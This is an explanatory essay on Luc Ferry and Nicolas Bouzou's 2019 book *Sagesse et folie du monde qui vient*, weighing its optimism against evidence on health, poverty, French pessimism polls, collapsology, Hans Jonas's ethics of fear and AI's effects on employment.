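# Luc Ferry and Nicolas Bouzou's "Sagesse et folie du monde qui vient" (2019)

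## The book, its authors and its reception

*Sagesse et folie du monde qui vient* ("Wisdom and madness of the coming world") is a 2019 French essay by the philosopher Luc Ferry and the economist Nicolas Bouzou. They ask why a society whose health and working conditions have improved so much dreads the future, including artificial intelligence (AI), and how adults and children should prepare for it. Ferry is a former education minister, Bouzou founded an economics consultancy, and both appear often in the French media.

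XO Éditions published the 437-page book in Paris with the subtitle *Comment s'y préparer, comment y préparer nos enfants* ("How to prepare for it, how to prepare our children for it"). Library cataloguers filed it under social change and civilisation since 2000. The bookseller Hamelyn lists a later paperback under the ISBN 9782290228814, without a publisher or a date. Its publisher is almost certainly J'ai lu, whose paperback of Ferry's *La révolution transhumaniste* (2017) has an ISBN that begins with the same digits, 978-2-290.

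### The argument in outline

The fullest outline of the thesis is a few lines of Spanish sales copy from Hamelyn. Ferry and Bouzou start by looking for the causes of widespread pessimism. They ask why people ignore advances in health and working conditions and fear the "third industrial revolution", with its AI and robots. They also discuss conspiracy theories, distrust of Europe and a lack of faith in the future. Then they look for the conditions in which wisdom could win out over madness, so that people can face the century's challenges with courage and lucidity.

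Ferry uses "the third industrial revolution" to mean the wave of change that he dates from the invention of the Web in 1990. Introducing a separate recording on the subject, he lists eight innovations: nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing (big data and connected objects), AI, 3D printing, robotics, the hybridisation of humans and machines, and stem-cell research. Other writers number the revolutions differently; Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, puts AI in a fourth. The breadth of Ferry's list matters to the thesis because a person may welcome stem-cell treatments but dread robots, and it is unclear whether that person fears "the third industrial revolution".

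Long-run data can largely settle whether health and working conditions have improved, but not whether people are wrong to fear AI. Someone who knows all the life expectancy figures may still reasonably worry about what a new kind of machine will do to their job, because a good record with earlier inventions is only indirect evidence about the next one. Much of the book's case depends on how strong that evidence is.

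The fears in the list also differ in kind. Most conspiracy theories are mistaken beliefs about facts, distrust of Europe is a political judgement, and anxiety about AI is a forecast. If they all come from a single mood of pessimism, people who have one should tend to have the others, and only survey evidence could show that. Otherwise, "madness" in the title covers some plainly irrational attitudes and others that may turn out to be right.

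### Ferry and Bouzou before 2019

Ferry taught political philosophy at several French universities before serving as minister for youth, national education and research under President Jacques Chirac from May 2002 to March 2004. By 2019 he had been arguing against predictions of decline for decades. In *The New Ecological Order* (1992) he attacked deep ecology, which holds that nature has moral standing independent of human interests.

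The "wisdom" of the 2019 title is also a theme of Ferry's earlier work. He sees philosophy as a response to human mortality. In *Luc Ferry pédagogue*, a review of another of his books, the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit quotes his definition of philosophy as a doctrine of salvation without God, "a secular spirituality". *Vaincre les peurs* ("Overcoming fears"), which Ferry published in 2006, has a subtitle about the love of wisdom. *Apprendre à vivre* ("Learning to live"), from the same year, is a philosophical treatise for the younger generations, and it won the Prix Aujourd'hui, according to UNPI Val de Loire's speaker biography, *Luc Ferry*. The 2019 book's subject, preparing children for the future, is in keeping with these works and with Ferry's past as education minister.

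Ferry's most direct forerunner to the 2019 essay is *La révolution transhumaniste* (Plon, 2016), which covers new medical technology and the "collaborative" economy of Uber, Airbnb and the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar. In his own summary of the book, Ferry calls some of the prospects exciting and others frightening, and says he wants to rehabilitate regulation as a philosophical ideal. He also disagrees with Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who expects collaborative platforms to end capitalism and replace it with a world of free goods and care for others. Ferry suspects that they lead instead to a venal, deregulating "hyperliberalism".

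Bouzou, a graduate of Paris-Dauphine and Sciences Po, is a liberal in the French sense: he favours lower public spending, fewer civil servants and lower taxes on business. His optimism about technology also predates the joint book. The e-book seller Readzis summarises his *On entend l'arbre tomber mais pas la forêt pousser* (2013) as arguing that the economy was going through a transformation rather than a lasting depression, that nanotechnology, biology, renewable energy and AI would change the world more than the printing press, the steam engine or electricity had, and that organisations that failed to adapt would disappear.

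Three years later, Bouzou gave more space to those who lose from innovation. In Readzis' summary of *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world"), many jobs appear and many vanish, salaried work slowly gives way to self-employment, and the anxiety of watching an old world collapse feeds political extremism. Bouzou's remedy there is a "conservative progressivism" that organises the move into the future around the family, classical culture and aesthetics. By 2016, he had already linked technical change to anxiety and political madness, and suggested that an economy of rapid innovation needs something stable beside it.

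In 2006 Bouzou founded Asterès, a consultancy that sells economic studies to companies and public bodies. In 2022 the press revealed that he had received €10,000 for a 2016 report supporting Uber's expansion in France. The fee does not make his economic arguments false, but it is a good reason to ask for independent figures wherever they touch on labour law or platforms like Uber.

His short-term forecasts also call for caution. In 2019, the year the joint book came out, he put the probability of a violent stock-market crash that year at close to 100 per cent, but none occurred. One wrong market forecast is weak evidence against a thesis about two centuries of progress, but it shows how confident a media economist can be in a guess.

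It is unclear who wrote which part of *Sagesse et folie*. The library record lists Ferry as the main author and Bouzou as the second, but it has no table of contents and does not show how they divided the chapters. Their earlier books suggest that either man could have written on philosophy or economics. Ferry had written about innovation and capitalism in *L'innovation destructrice* (2014), and Bouzou had asked in his 2016 book how to regulate the selection of embryos, a subject Ferry also wrote about that year. It is therefore safer to credit the essay's claims to both.

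### The terms of the debate

*Creative destruction* is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that innovation drives growth by making older products, firms and jobs obsolete. In *Le capitalisme et la destruction créatrice*, a review of one of Ferry's earlier books in Le Quotidien du médecin, the reviewer describes the process as a headlong rush that never stops, and adds that Ferry constantly reminds his readers how much better people live than fifty years ago. *Complementarity* means that a technology raises the value of human work instead of replacing it. Ferry has since used the word in the subtitle of *IA* (2025), a book about whether to expect a "grand remplacement" or complementarity from AI. French readers know the phrase "grand remplacement" from a conspiracy theory about immigration. The blurb on the book site Margins presents organising the complementarity of humans and AI as the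 way to ward off fear.

*Catastrophism* is the habit of judging the present and deciding policy according to an expected disaster. This definition is close to the one Lourme (2013) gives in *L'apocalypse qui vient*, a review of the philosopher Michaël Fœssel's *Après la fin du monde* ("After the end of the world", 2012). Fœssel also criticised catastrophism. According to Lourme, he wanted to free the present and give meaning back to the human capacity to decide. That aim does not require a belief in progress, so a reader can reject government by emergency without accepting Ferry and Bouzou's optimistic claims about health and work.

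*Collapsology* is a French movement whose members study and expect the collapse of industrial society. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens named it in 2015. In *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"), a "little manual" for present generations, they present it as a multidisciplinary study and say explicitly that it is not a messianic prediction. Ferry and Bouzou disagree with the collapsologists about what is coming, but both camps have written books to prepare readers for it.

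*Transhumanism* is the project of using technology to improve human capacities and lengthen life, beyond curing disease. The boundary with medicine is blurred. *L'éternité et après*, a review of Ferry on the subject in Le Quotidien du médecin, starts with the repair of organs and functions after illness or accident, which hardly anybody opposes, then moves on to the genomes of embryos and the choice of a child's character traits. *Posthumanism* here means the more radical project of merging humans with machines or replacing them, though other authors use the word differently. Ferry uses *weak AI* for systems that perform intellectual tasks without awareness and *strong AI* for systems that would be conscious and have a will of their own, so a machine that outperformed every human at every task could still be weak AI.

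### The joint recording and the reception

Ferry and Bouzou also made a recording together, *Contre les idéologies du déclin* ("Against the ideologies of decline"), which the French audio label Frémeaux released on 4 October 2019. The description in ArkivMusic's *Contre idéologies du déclin* (2019) opens with "No, it was not better before!" The two men measure the progress of the past two centuries and describe innovation as a creative destruction that upsets established orders and so produces fear and uncertainty. They grant that many challenges remain, but oppose a "defeatist and reactionary apathy" that they find mainly among intellectuals and in the media.

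The recording and the book share the main argument that progress is real, that people fail to recognise it and are frightened by innovation, and that the right response is confident lucidity. Their emphasis differs somewhat. Creative destruction is central to ArkivMusic's description of the recording but absent from Hamelyn's outline of the book, where AI, robotics, conspiracy theories and Europe are prominent. The recording is therefore good evidence of what Ferry and Bouzou jointly believed in 2019, but a claim made in the recording is not necessarily made in the book, or vice versa. Frémeaux, the recording's label, also sells a six-disc recording of the opposing side, with Servigne and Stevens on collapse.

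Reviews, interviews and sales figures for *Sagesse et folie* are hard to find, but this doesn't mean that few people read or debated it. Both authors already had a large audience when it came out. Bouzou's previous joint book, *La Comédie (in)humaine* (2018), with the philosopher Julia de Funès, sold more than 50,000 copies.

The most useful criticism comes from Droit's remarks on another book, Ferry's *Dictionnaire amoureux de la philosophie*, which has some 1,500 pages and several hundred entries. Droit admires Ferry's clarity and says that one need not share all his positions to praise the way he addresses everybody in accessible language. But he thinks Ferry, though right in substance, sometimes overstates his case when he rejects theories of decline and insists on the benefits of science and technology and on people's ingratitude for them. The 2019 essay shares this theme. Bouzou had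 no part in the dictionary, but readers can check each claim in the essay for the same overstatement.

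## Long-run data: the case for progress and against collapse

Droit thought Ferry was right in substance but tended to overstate, and that judgment fits the historical part of the essay's argument. Ferry and Bouzou start from gains in health and working conditions that are real and large, but it is less clear that people overlook them.

### Health, working hours and poverty

Around 1820, French life expectancy at birth was about 40 years. INSEE, the national statistics office, gives 63.4 years for men and 69.2 for women in 1950, and 80.0 and 85.6 in 2024. The United Nations estimates that world life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 in 2024. Much of the early gain came from fewer infant deaths, so the 1820 figure does not mean that most adults died at 40.

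Working time in France has roughly halved since 1870. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that a full-time production worker worked more than 3,100 hours a year then, while the average French worker now works about 1,500. The comparison is rough because the modern average includes part-timers and the 1870 figure leaves out farms. Hours also don't measure how tiring, dangerous or closely supervised a job is, which is much of what people mean by working conditions.

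Extreme poverty has fallen fastest. Measured by the World Bank's current line of $3 a day, it fell from more than 40 per cent of the world's population in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2025. Most of the decline took place in Asia, above all in China, and the global decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

Progress on this scale can still include reversals. French infant mortality rose from 3.5 deaths per thousand births in 2011 to 4.1 in 2024. That rise is small compared with the improvement since 1820, but it is bad for a rich country. Someone who complains about maternity wards today may know that they were worse in 1950.

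However, many people do get the long trends wrong. In 2017, the pollster Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about extreme poverty, and about half thought it was rising. Ferry and Bouzou's complaint is fair on that point.

### Why people are pessimistic anyway

In their joint recording, Ferry and Bouzou blame the gloom on creative destruction and on defeatism among intellectuals and in the media. Other optimists add that as people live better, they become more sensitive to what is still missing.

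Bouzou's firm, Asterès, paid for one of the best tests of these ideas. In Ifop's *Le regard des Français sur l’avenir* (2019), an online poll of 1,007 adults that November, 15 per cent thought the world was going through a period of progress and 53 per cent a period of regression. The answers about the future were similar, at 21 and 52 per cent. The future worried 84 per cent and excited 38 per cent, so many must have felt both. In a later Ifop poll for Asterès, from November 2023, 85 per cent were worried, according to CosmeticOBS's *Ecology*. The figure had barely changed despite a pandemic and a war in Europe, perhaps because it was already so high.

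The pollsters also asked an open question about what came to mind when people thought of the future. More than a third mentioned their surroundings, a category ranging from ecology to immigration and crime, and more than a third mentioned money, poverty or work. Innovation and technology were only one entry in a miscellaneous category. This fits poorly with the essay's view that fear of the third industrial revolution is a major part of French pessimism. Creative destruction could still lie behind the answers about money and jobs, since people may dread poverty because of automation, but Ifop did not ask about that link.

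Surveys of well-being suggest that the French are more pessimistic about the future than about their present lives. *Les Français et l’avenir* (2023), from the French economic research centre CEPREMAP, compares 16 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Only two have an average below 5, and they concern the next generation's prospects in France and in Europe. The lowest average among the questions about present life is around 6, for work-life balance. CEPREMAP's *Le Bien-être des Français* (2024) found that in December 2023, satisfaction with life and with living standards was stable and fear of financial trouble was receding, but views of the future were still getting worse.

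Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Le paradoxe de l'optimisme* reports that 58 per cent of respondents across the European Union were optimistic about their own future, while 58 per cent were pessimistic about their country's. This gap is consistent with the theory that the media are to blame for pessimism, because people know their own lives at first hand and their country mostly from the news. In France, 69 per cent were pessimistic about the country, but 61 per cent were also pessimistic about their own lives, which news coverage cannot easily explain.

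The recording's "No, it was not better before!" is a reply to a widely held view. According to Bristielle and Guerra, 69 per cent of the French agreed in September 2021 that "it was better before" in France, and about 75 per cent thought the country was in decline. On health and hours of work, those who preferred the past were wrong. But they may have been thinking of safe streets, secure jobs or France's rank in the world, which life expectancy figures do not measure. A comparison with 1950 is also little comfort to parents who worry about how their children will live in 2050.

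### The poll on the end of civilisation

Between 2 and 15 October 2019, Ifop carried out an online survey for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialist Party. Ifop told respondents that some people think "civilisation as we know it will collapse in the years to come", and asked how far they agreed. In France, 65 per cent agreed, including those who only leaned towards agreement. Cassely and Fourquet (2020), in *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?*, give the results for five countries.

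| Country | Respondents | Expect a collapse | Expect it within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,001 | 71% | 29% |
| France | 1,003 | 65% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 1,004 | 56% | 18% |
| United States | 1,019 | 52% | 19% |
| Germany | 1,004 | 39% | 22% |

With samples of this size, the sampling error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the gap between France and Germany is far too wide to be chance. The wording is a bigger problem, because it presents only one view, which encourages people to agree, and mentions no cause. When Ifop put its open question to another French sample a month later, only about 6 per cent mentioned catastrophe, collapse or chaos. Open questions always produce lower figures, but the difference suggests that many of the 65 per cent were agreeing with a gloomy statement rather than reporting a settled belief.

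When asked about causes, 32 per cent of the French who agreed said that living conditions would worsen gradually, without a sudden collapse. Another 27 per cent named global warming and overconsumption, 15 per cent uncontrolled migration and 14 per cent civil war or growing social tension. About 18 per cent of the whole French sample therefore believed in the ecological collapse that many books describe.

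In the other four countries, young people were more likely than old people to expect collapse. In France, 59 per cent of under-35s expected it, slightly fewer than the 62 per cent of over-65s. Income and politics mattered more than age. Half of the well-off expected collapse, compared with three-quarters of people on modest incomes and 64 per cent of the very poorest. Only 39 per cent of supporters of President Emmanuel Macron's party expected it, compared with 71 to 76 per cent on the mainstream right, the far right and the radical left. Cassely and Fourquet interpret the belief as a sign of powerlessness among people who put up with their economic situation and see no way out of it.

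That reading fits the data better than the idea that defeatism is found mainly among intellectuals and in the media. Intellectuals may have supplied the vocabulary, but people without any diploma were the most likely to agree, at 73 per cent. The ranking of countries also makes it less likely that ignorance of progress is the main cause, since Italians live longer than Germans or Americans but were the most likely to expect collapse. Cassely and Fourquet point instead to Germany's stronger economy and institutions. Their explanation is plausible, but five countries are too few to confirm it.

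### What the collapsologists argue

Servigne and Stevens's 2015 argument is more careful than the poll question suggests. They borrow their definition from Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, who describes collapse as a process after which most people can no longer get water, food, housing, clothing and energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law. It could take decades and strike some regions long before others.

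Their case rests on the links between crises. Companies extract the easiest oil and gas first, so each new barrel takes more energy to produce and leaves less for everything else. Banks lend on the assumption that the economy will grow, and growth has so far needed cheap energy. A shortage of energy could therefore set off a financial crisis, which would cut the investment that new energy sources require. A warmer climate and poorer soils reduce harvests, and adapting to them takes more money and energy. Long supply chains spread a failure in one place to many others. Societies find it hard to change because their roads, farms, pensions and jobs depend on the present system.

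*L'auteur effondriste* (Knobloch, 2023) examines how these writers build their authority. Knobloch notes that they consider collapse inevitable but distrust exact predictions of it. They draw on the sciences and openly want to add intuition, emotion and ethics. The 2015 book had sold more than 100,000 copies by 2021.

Collapsologists can accept every figure for life expectancy and poverty and still claim that the growth behind these gains is using up what it depends on. The strongest evidence against this claim is that people have so often overcome shortages. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but higher-yielding crops helped to prevent this. The world economy also came through the pandemic of 2020 and the energy shock of 2022 without the chain reaction that collapsologists think possible. Knobloch warns, however, against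 dismissing a forecast merely because people have always predicted the end of the world. The failure of earlier predictions is not evidence about the state of the soil or the climate.

In their 2019 recording, Ferry and Bouzou answer this outlook with the record of progress and the charge of apathy. Two years later, Ferry alone set out an alternative in *Les sept écologies*. Follonier (2021), in *Ecomodernism, an interesting path to a joyful ecology*, explains that Ferry sorts environmental thought into seven currents and sides with the ecomodernists, who want a circular economy that wastes as few resources as possible. In the summary on Les libraires' *Les sept écologies* (2021), ecomodernism stands for green growth, and the subtitle promises an alternative to "punitive ecology". Ecomodernism is a better answer to Servigne and Stevens than the historical record alone, because it proposes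 a way to keep the gains of progress while using fewer resources. It works only if economies can cut their use of materials and energy fast enough, which the collapsologists deny.

The evidence for the charge of apathy is mixed. Vincent's Le Monde article *Les collapsologues en font-ils trop ?* (2019) describes research by the sociologist Alexandra Bidet on online groups that discuss how to live with collapse. Bidet found that the prospect of disaster did not make members passive; they exchanged ideas for using less energy and polluting less. But these members are committed volunteers, and the much larger public covered by the Ifop poll looks more resigned.

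### Critics who accept the ecological diagnosis

Six French researchers, including the climatologist Jean Jouzel, wrote in August 2019 that a collapse was possible but not certain. They expected several partial collapses that together could make a decent human life impossible. Vincent reports that Jouzel thinks humanity will instead "grill over a low heat".

Much of the sharpest criticism of collapsology comes from the left. The philosopher Pierre Charbonnier agrees with the collapsologists that just societies can no longer be built on growth. He concludes that social movements should confront the interests that profit from accumulation, whereas Servigne and his co-authors recommend mutual aid and an inner journey. Charbonnier asks what use an inner journey is to the people hit by Cyclone Idai in Mozambique in 2019. Other critics on the left call the idea of collapse Western-centred, since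 hundreds of millions of people already lack enough water, food or energy.

In *La collapsologie, une impasse réactionnaire*, written for the anti-globalisation association Attac, Treillet (2020) grants that the world's crises are interconnected but finds collapsology's scientific status very fragile. In Ballast's interview *Collapsologie : toutes les dérives idéologiques sont possibles* (2019), the ecosocialist Daniel Tanuro wants a socialism that stops pursuing ever more production. Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, whose book the Ministère de l'Agriculture reviewed, accept the loss of biodiversity and the dramatic effects of climate change, but they deny that collapsology is a science and see it as a collection of trends, intuitions and moral criteria.

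Servigne conceded part of the point in a 2022 interview with the Brazilian institute IHU. He said that the debate had become largely irrational, that he and his colleagues had lost control of it, and that Cochet's 2019 book had irritated many people by presenting a single scenario as certain.

These critics weaken the forecast of an inevitable collapse, which helps Ferry and Bouzou, but they don't support the further claim that the public's fear is mostly folly. The slow grilling Jouzel describes would also be a disaster, and life expectancy could stay very high for some time while the world headed towards it.

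### Jonas's case for fear and Ferry's reply

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) gave the most influential argument for taking fear seriously, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Modern technology can do harm on a scale that nobody has experienced, so people cannot learn to avoid it from experience. They have to imagine the harm and let themselves be moved by it. Jonas called this a "heuristic of fear" because people discover what they value when they picture losing it. According to a lecture text from the Académie de Besançon (2022), he meant fear *for* something, such as the existence of humanity, more than fear *of* a danger. In this sense fear is a kind of knowledge and even a virtue that people should want to feel.

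Where a technology might destroy humanity or the conditions for a truly human life, Jonas therefore gives the bad forecast more weight than the good one, even if the good one is more likely. He thought people may gamble with their own fortunes but have no right to stake the existence of everyone who comes after them. A long record of progress does not refute this rule, because it applies to harms that are unlikely and final.

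An obvious weakness of the rule is that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any invention, and also for the decision to do without it. A society that gave up a new vaccine out of fear, for example, might suffer the epidemic the vaccine would have stopped. To apply the rule sensibly, people need some estimate of which disasters are credible, and for that they still need evidence and probability.

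Ferry attacked Jonas on other grounds in *The New Ecological Order*. The economist Hourcade (1993) reports and disputes this attack in *Les sciences entre philosophie et mass média ou l'incertaine légitimité*. Ferry places Jonas among the popular philosophers inspired by deep ecology. He argues that Jonas contradicts himself by wanting to treat non-human things as ends in themselves while admitting that nature is not a person and cannot make commitments to us. He also recalls that in the late 1970s Jonas still credited totalitarian states with the "merit" of strictly planning consumption and imposing a healthy frugality.

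Hourcade thinks the contradiction disappears when one reads Jonas in his religious context. In that tradition nature is not divine, but people should heed its signals about what they are doing. On the politics, he replies that Jonas wrote against *The Principle of Hope*, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, because he believed utopian hope led to tyranny more readily than fear did. The remark about frugality is still a fair warning of how a politics of fear might treat democracy, and Hourcade himself accepts that prophets of doom can be as manipulative as people who promise utopias. But he rightly complains that Ferry deals with the heuristic of fear only in passing, while refuting deep ecology. Jonas's possible sympathies have no bearing on whether an irreversible harm deserves extra weight. The same question arises about machines that might surpass their makers.

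Hourcade objected mainly to what Ferry said about climate science. He says the book keeps to deep ecology, and he accepts its central thesis that an anti-humanist ecology exists. In press and broadcast interviews to promote the book, however, Ferry declared that there was no greenhouse problem. He relied on the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff and on a book by Yves Lenoir whose subtitle refers to a "planetary manipulation", and he appealed to "serious scientists" without examining the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Hourcade thought Ferry was addressing the public with a philosopher's authority on a question that philosophy did not qualify him to judge.

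Events have gone against the position that Hourcade attributes to Ferry. In 2024 the planet was about 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Whether or not Ferry ever answered Hourcade directly, his support for ecomodernism in 2021 concerns how to repair environmental damage, not whether it is happening. The episode still matters to the 2019 essay because a writer who expects alarms to be false will usually be right, since most are, and may therefore be slow to recognise a true one.

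### What two centuries without a collapse can prove

Simple arithmetic shows how far the historical record can reassure anyone. As an illustration only, suppose that industrial civilisation has run for 200 years without collapsing and that the risk of collapse, *p*, has been the same every year. The probability of getting through all 200 years is then (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of *p* at which so long a run of luck would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

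(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1.5 per cent a year.

At that rate, the chance of at least one collapse in the next 50 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, or about 53 per cent. Two centuries without a collapse are therefore only just compatible with a child born today having a more than even chance of seeing one by age 50.

The upper bound is not evidence that the risk is anywhere near that high. With a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of 200 quiet years would have been 98 per cent, so the record fits that figure far better than it fits the bound. The record does not show whether the risk is small, tiny or zero.

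The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is constant. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and if they are the danger that matters, the relevant record is about 80 years long. By the same calculation, the yearly risk could then be as high as 3.7 per cent, or about 85 per cent over 50 years. For a danger that began last year, the record is almost useless. Wealth and medicine may instead have lowered the risk, by making societies better at surviving shocks than they were in 1820. The average of the past two centuries is a poor guide to which of these possibilities is right, so one has to study the particular danger, be it warheads, harvests or debt.

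## Economic reasoning: AI, jobs and what children should learn

Economists can study the threat to jobs directly, because firms have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries. Ferry and Bouzou discuss the fear of AI and robots, but the outline of their 2019 essay contains no forecast for jobs. The reasoning behind their confidence is in earlier books that each wrote separately, Ferry's *L'innovation destructrice* (2014) and Bouzou's *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man", 2017). The joint essay probably repeats much of that reasoning.

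### How innovation destroys and creates jobs

Optimism about creative destruction rests on what it creates. Melchior, a French economics website, quotes a definition by the economists Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel in which new jobs and activities constantly replace old ones. The definition doesn't imply that there will be as many new jobs as old ones, or that the same people will get them.

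The usual reason for expecting enough new jobs is that saving labour lowers prices. When a firm finds a way to do the same work in fewer hours, its costs fall. Its competitors copy it, and they all cut their prices to keep their customers. People then buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else, and firms hire workers to meet the extra demand, some of them in activities that did not exist before. The economist James Bessen gives the example of American weaving. During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it.

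Bouzou thinks people have always underestimated this process. *A full employment society is essential* (Jutzet, 2018), a favourable review of the 2017 book, reports that Bouzou traces the fear back to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who suppressed the invention of unbreakable glass because it might devalue gold and silver. The lesson is that a government that slows the destruction of jobs also slows their creation. Jutzet therefore rejects a tax on robots and wants the state to help people adapt.

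The review cites two statistics in support. The first is that world unemployment fell from 6.4 per cent in 2000 to 5.8 per cent in 2016, while the labour force grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion. This is good evidence that the machines of that period did not cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about the quality of work, because few people in poor countries can afford to be unemployed. The second is that unemployment is lowest in the countries with the most robots. This proves very little, since companies in Japan, Germany and South Korea install robots partly because workers there are scarce and expensive.

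Better-designed studies have produced conflicting results. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages and reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Xavier Jaravel studied French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015 and found that plants that automated took on more workers, even unskilled ones, while prices fell and sales rose. This is just what we would expect from Bouzou's argument. But across whole industries, employment rose only where firms faced international competition, so some of the gain probably came at the expense of workers abroad.

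Ferry is less cheerful about the process. In *L'innovation destructrice*, he argues that innovation, not degrowth, will save us, but he also finds innovation destabilising and a source of anxiety. According to Le Quotidien du médecin, he thinks the race to replace products ever faster plunges people into a kind of "semi-madness", and that capitalism has no aim beyond producing objects and profits. He dwells on the loss of traditional values and authorities, in the arts as well as in family life. This may well be a real loss, but unemployment is a more urgent problem for a clerk who has just lost their job.

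### An illustration with 1,000 clerks

Imagine, purely as an illustration, 1,000 clerks who prepare documents for paying customers. AI doubles the output of each clerk, and competition halves the price. The number of clerks that firms then need depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each document now takes half as much of a clerk's time, so

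employment = 1,000 × 2^ε ÷ 2 = 1,000 × 2^(ε − 1).

With the same technology, the number of clerks needed depends on how strongly demand for documents responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent and firms need about 707 clerks. At an elasticity of 1, sales double and all 1,000 clerks keep their jobs. At 1.5, sales nearly triple and firms need about 1,414.

The result would be much worse if weak competition let firms keep half of the saving as profit, so that the price fell by only a quarter. It would also be much worse if AI did half of all the work, old and new, without any clerk.

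| Clerks needed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price halves | 707 | 1,000 | 1,414 |
| Price falls by only a quarter | 577 | 667 | 770 |
| Price halves, but AI does half the work alone | 354 | 500 | 707 |

The last row matters most for the debate about AI. A power loom still needed a weaver, so more cloth meant more work for weavers. This complementarity lasts as long as each extra unit of output requires human work. Once software can do both the old tasks and the new ones, demand can grow without any hiring. Deubel's *Un monde sans travail* reviews a book by the economist Daniel Susskind about where this could lead, to a world without enough paid work for everyone, in which inequality rises and large companies gain power.

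In a report described by HR Dive, the research arm of the job site Indeed also says that job creation depends on new tasks at which humans have an advantage. In its scenario where AI mainly replaces tasks, unemployment in the American information sector could reach 21.2 per cent by 2032. This is not a prediction, but it gives an idea of how much employment depends on that advantage.

The formula is too pessimistic in leaving out jobs created elsewhere. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 29 per cent less on documents and can buy other things with the money, which creates jobs in other industries. The formula also ignores wages and the months or years that people need to change occupation. Elasticity also changes over time. People want only so much cloth, and employment in American weaving eventually fell.

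In 2017 Bouzou answered the problem of the new tasks by predicting that humans would keep an advantage in work that needs social interaction, artistic creativity or good physical coordination, and that jobs in health and care would multiply. Jutzet adds that it is hard to make a machine invent a joke. It still seems reasonable to expect humans to keep their advantage in social and physical work, but no longer in creative work.

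### American office jobs in 2025 and 2026

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual figure is about 31.9 million. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

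The 1.5 million is the difference between a count and a projection, so it depends on the assumption that the old growth would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports them, since the decline started long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale, as Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out. According to two papers cited by SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT came out that November.

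According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), employment in finance, information and business services has nevertheless fallen 2 per cent from its peak, even though these sectors usually add jobs outside recessions.

The evidence is stronger for young people. The US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* uses employers' administrative records to compare industries state by state. In the 20 per cent of state-industry groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025), a 10-point increase in exposure to AI goes with an 11 per cent drop in demand for entry-level staff and a 7 per cent rise in demand for everyone else. AI may therefore complement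 experienced workers while replacing beginners. But the timing again casts doubt on AI as the cause, since hiring in the Census data dropped immediately, when AI models could do very little. SIEPR suggests remote work as another cause, because beginners learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

Edlich and Slok (2026) detected no effect of AI on employment in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's AI model Claude. But real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, and by 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. If they are right, people keep their jobs but firms take the gains, a possibility that the clerk formula leaves out. Their result is compatible with the Census paper, because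 an occupation's total employment can hold steady for some time while employers stop recruiting 22-year-olds.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for AI replacing workers, because chatbots do much the same work as the staff. The elasticity of demand is also likely to be low, since hardly anybody rings the bank more often because the call costs the bank less. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* describes a fixed "lump of calls to answer". A call costs between $2 and $10 with a human and a few cents with an AI agent. Even so, some companies that dismissed their call-centre staff rehired them soon afterwards, because the technology was not ready and customers preferred to talk to people.

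Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) think the industry could grow, because firms can buy more labour abroad when software removes language barriers. An early translation tool on eBay similarly raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. Bouzou could count the new jobs abroad as job creation, but they would be little comfort to a French operator whose job had moved overseas.

### France and Denmark

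The most prominent figure for France is a forecast that AI threatens nearly 5 million jobs, about one in six, by the end of the decade. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026) cites this estimate from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents, which tracks threatened and emerging jobs. A threatened job may survive in a different form, and nobody can check the estimate yet.

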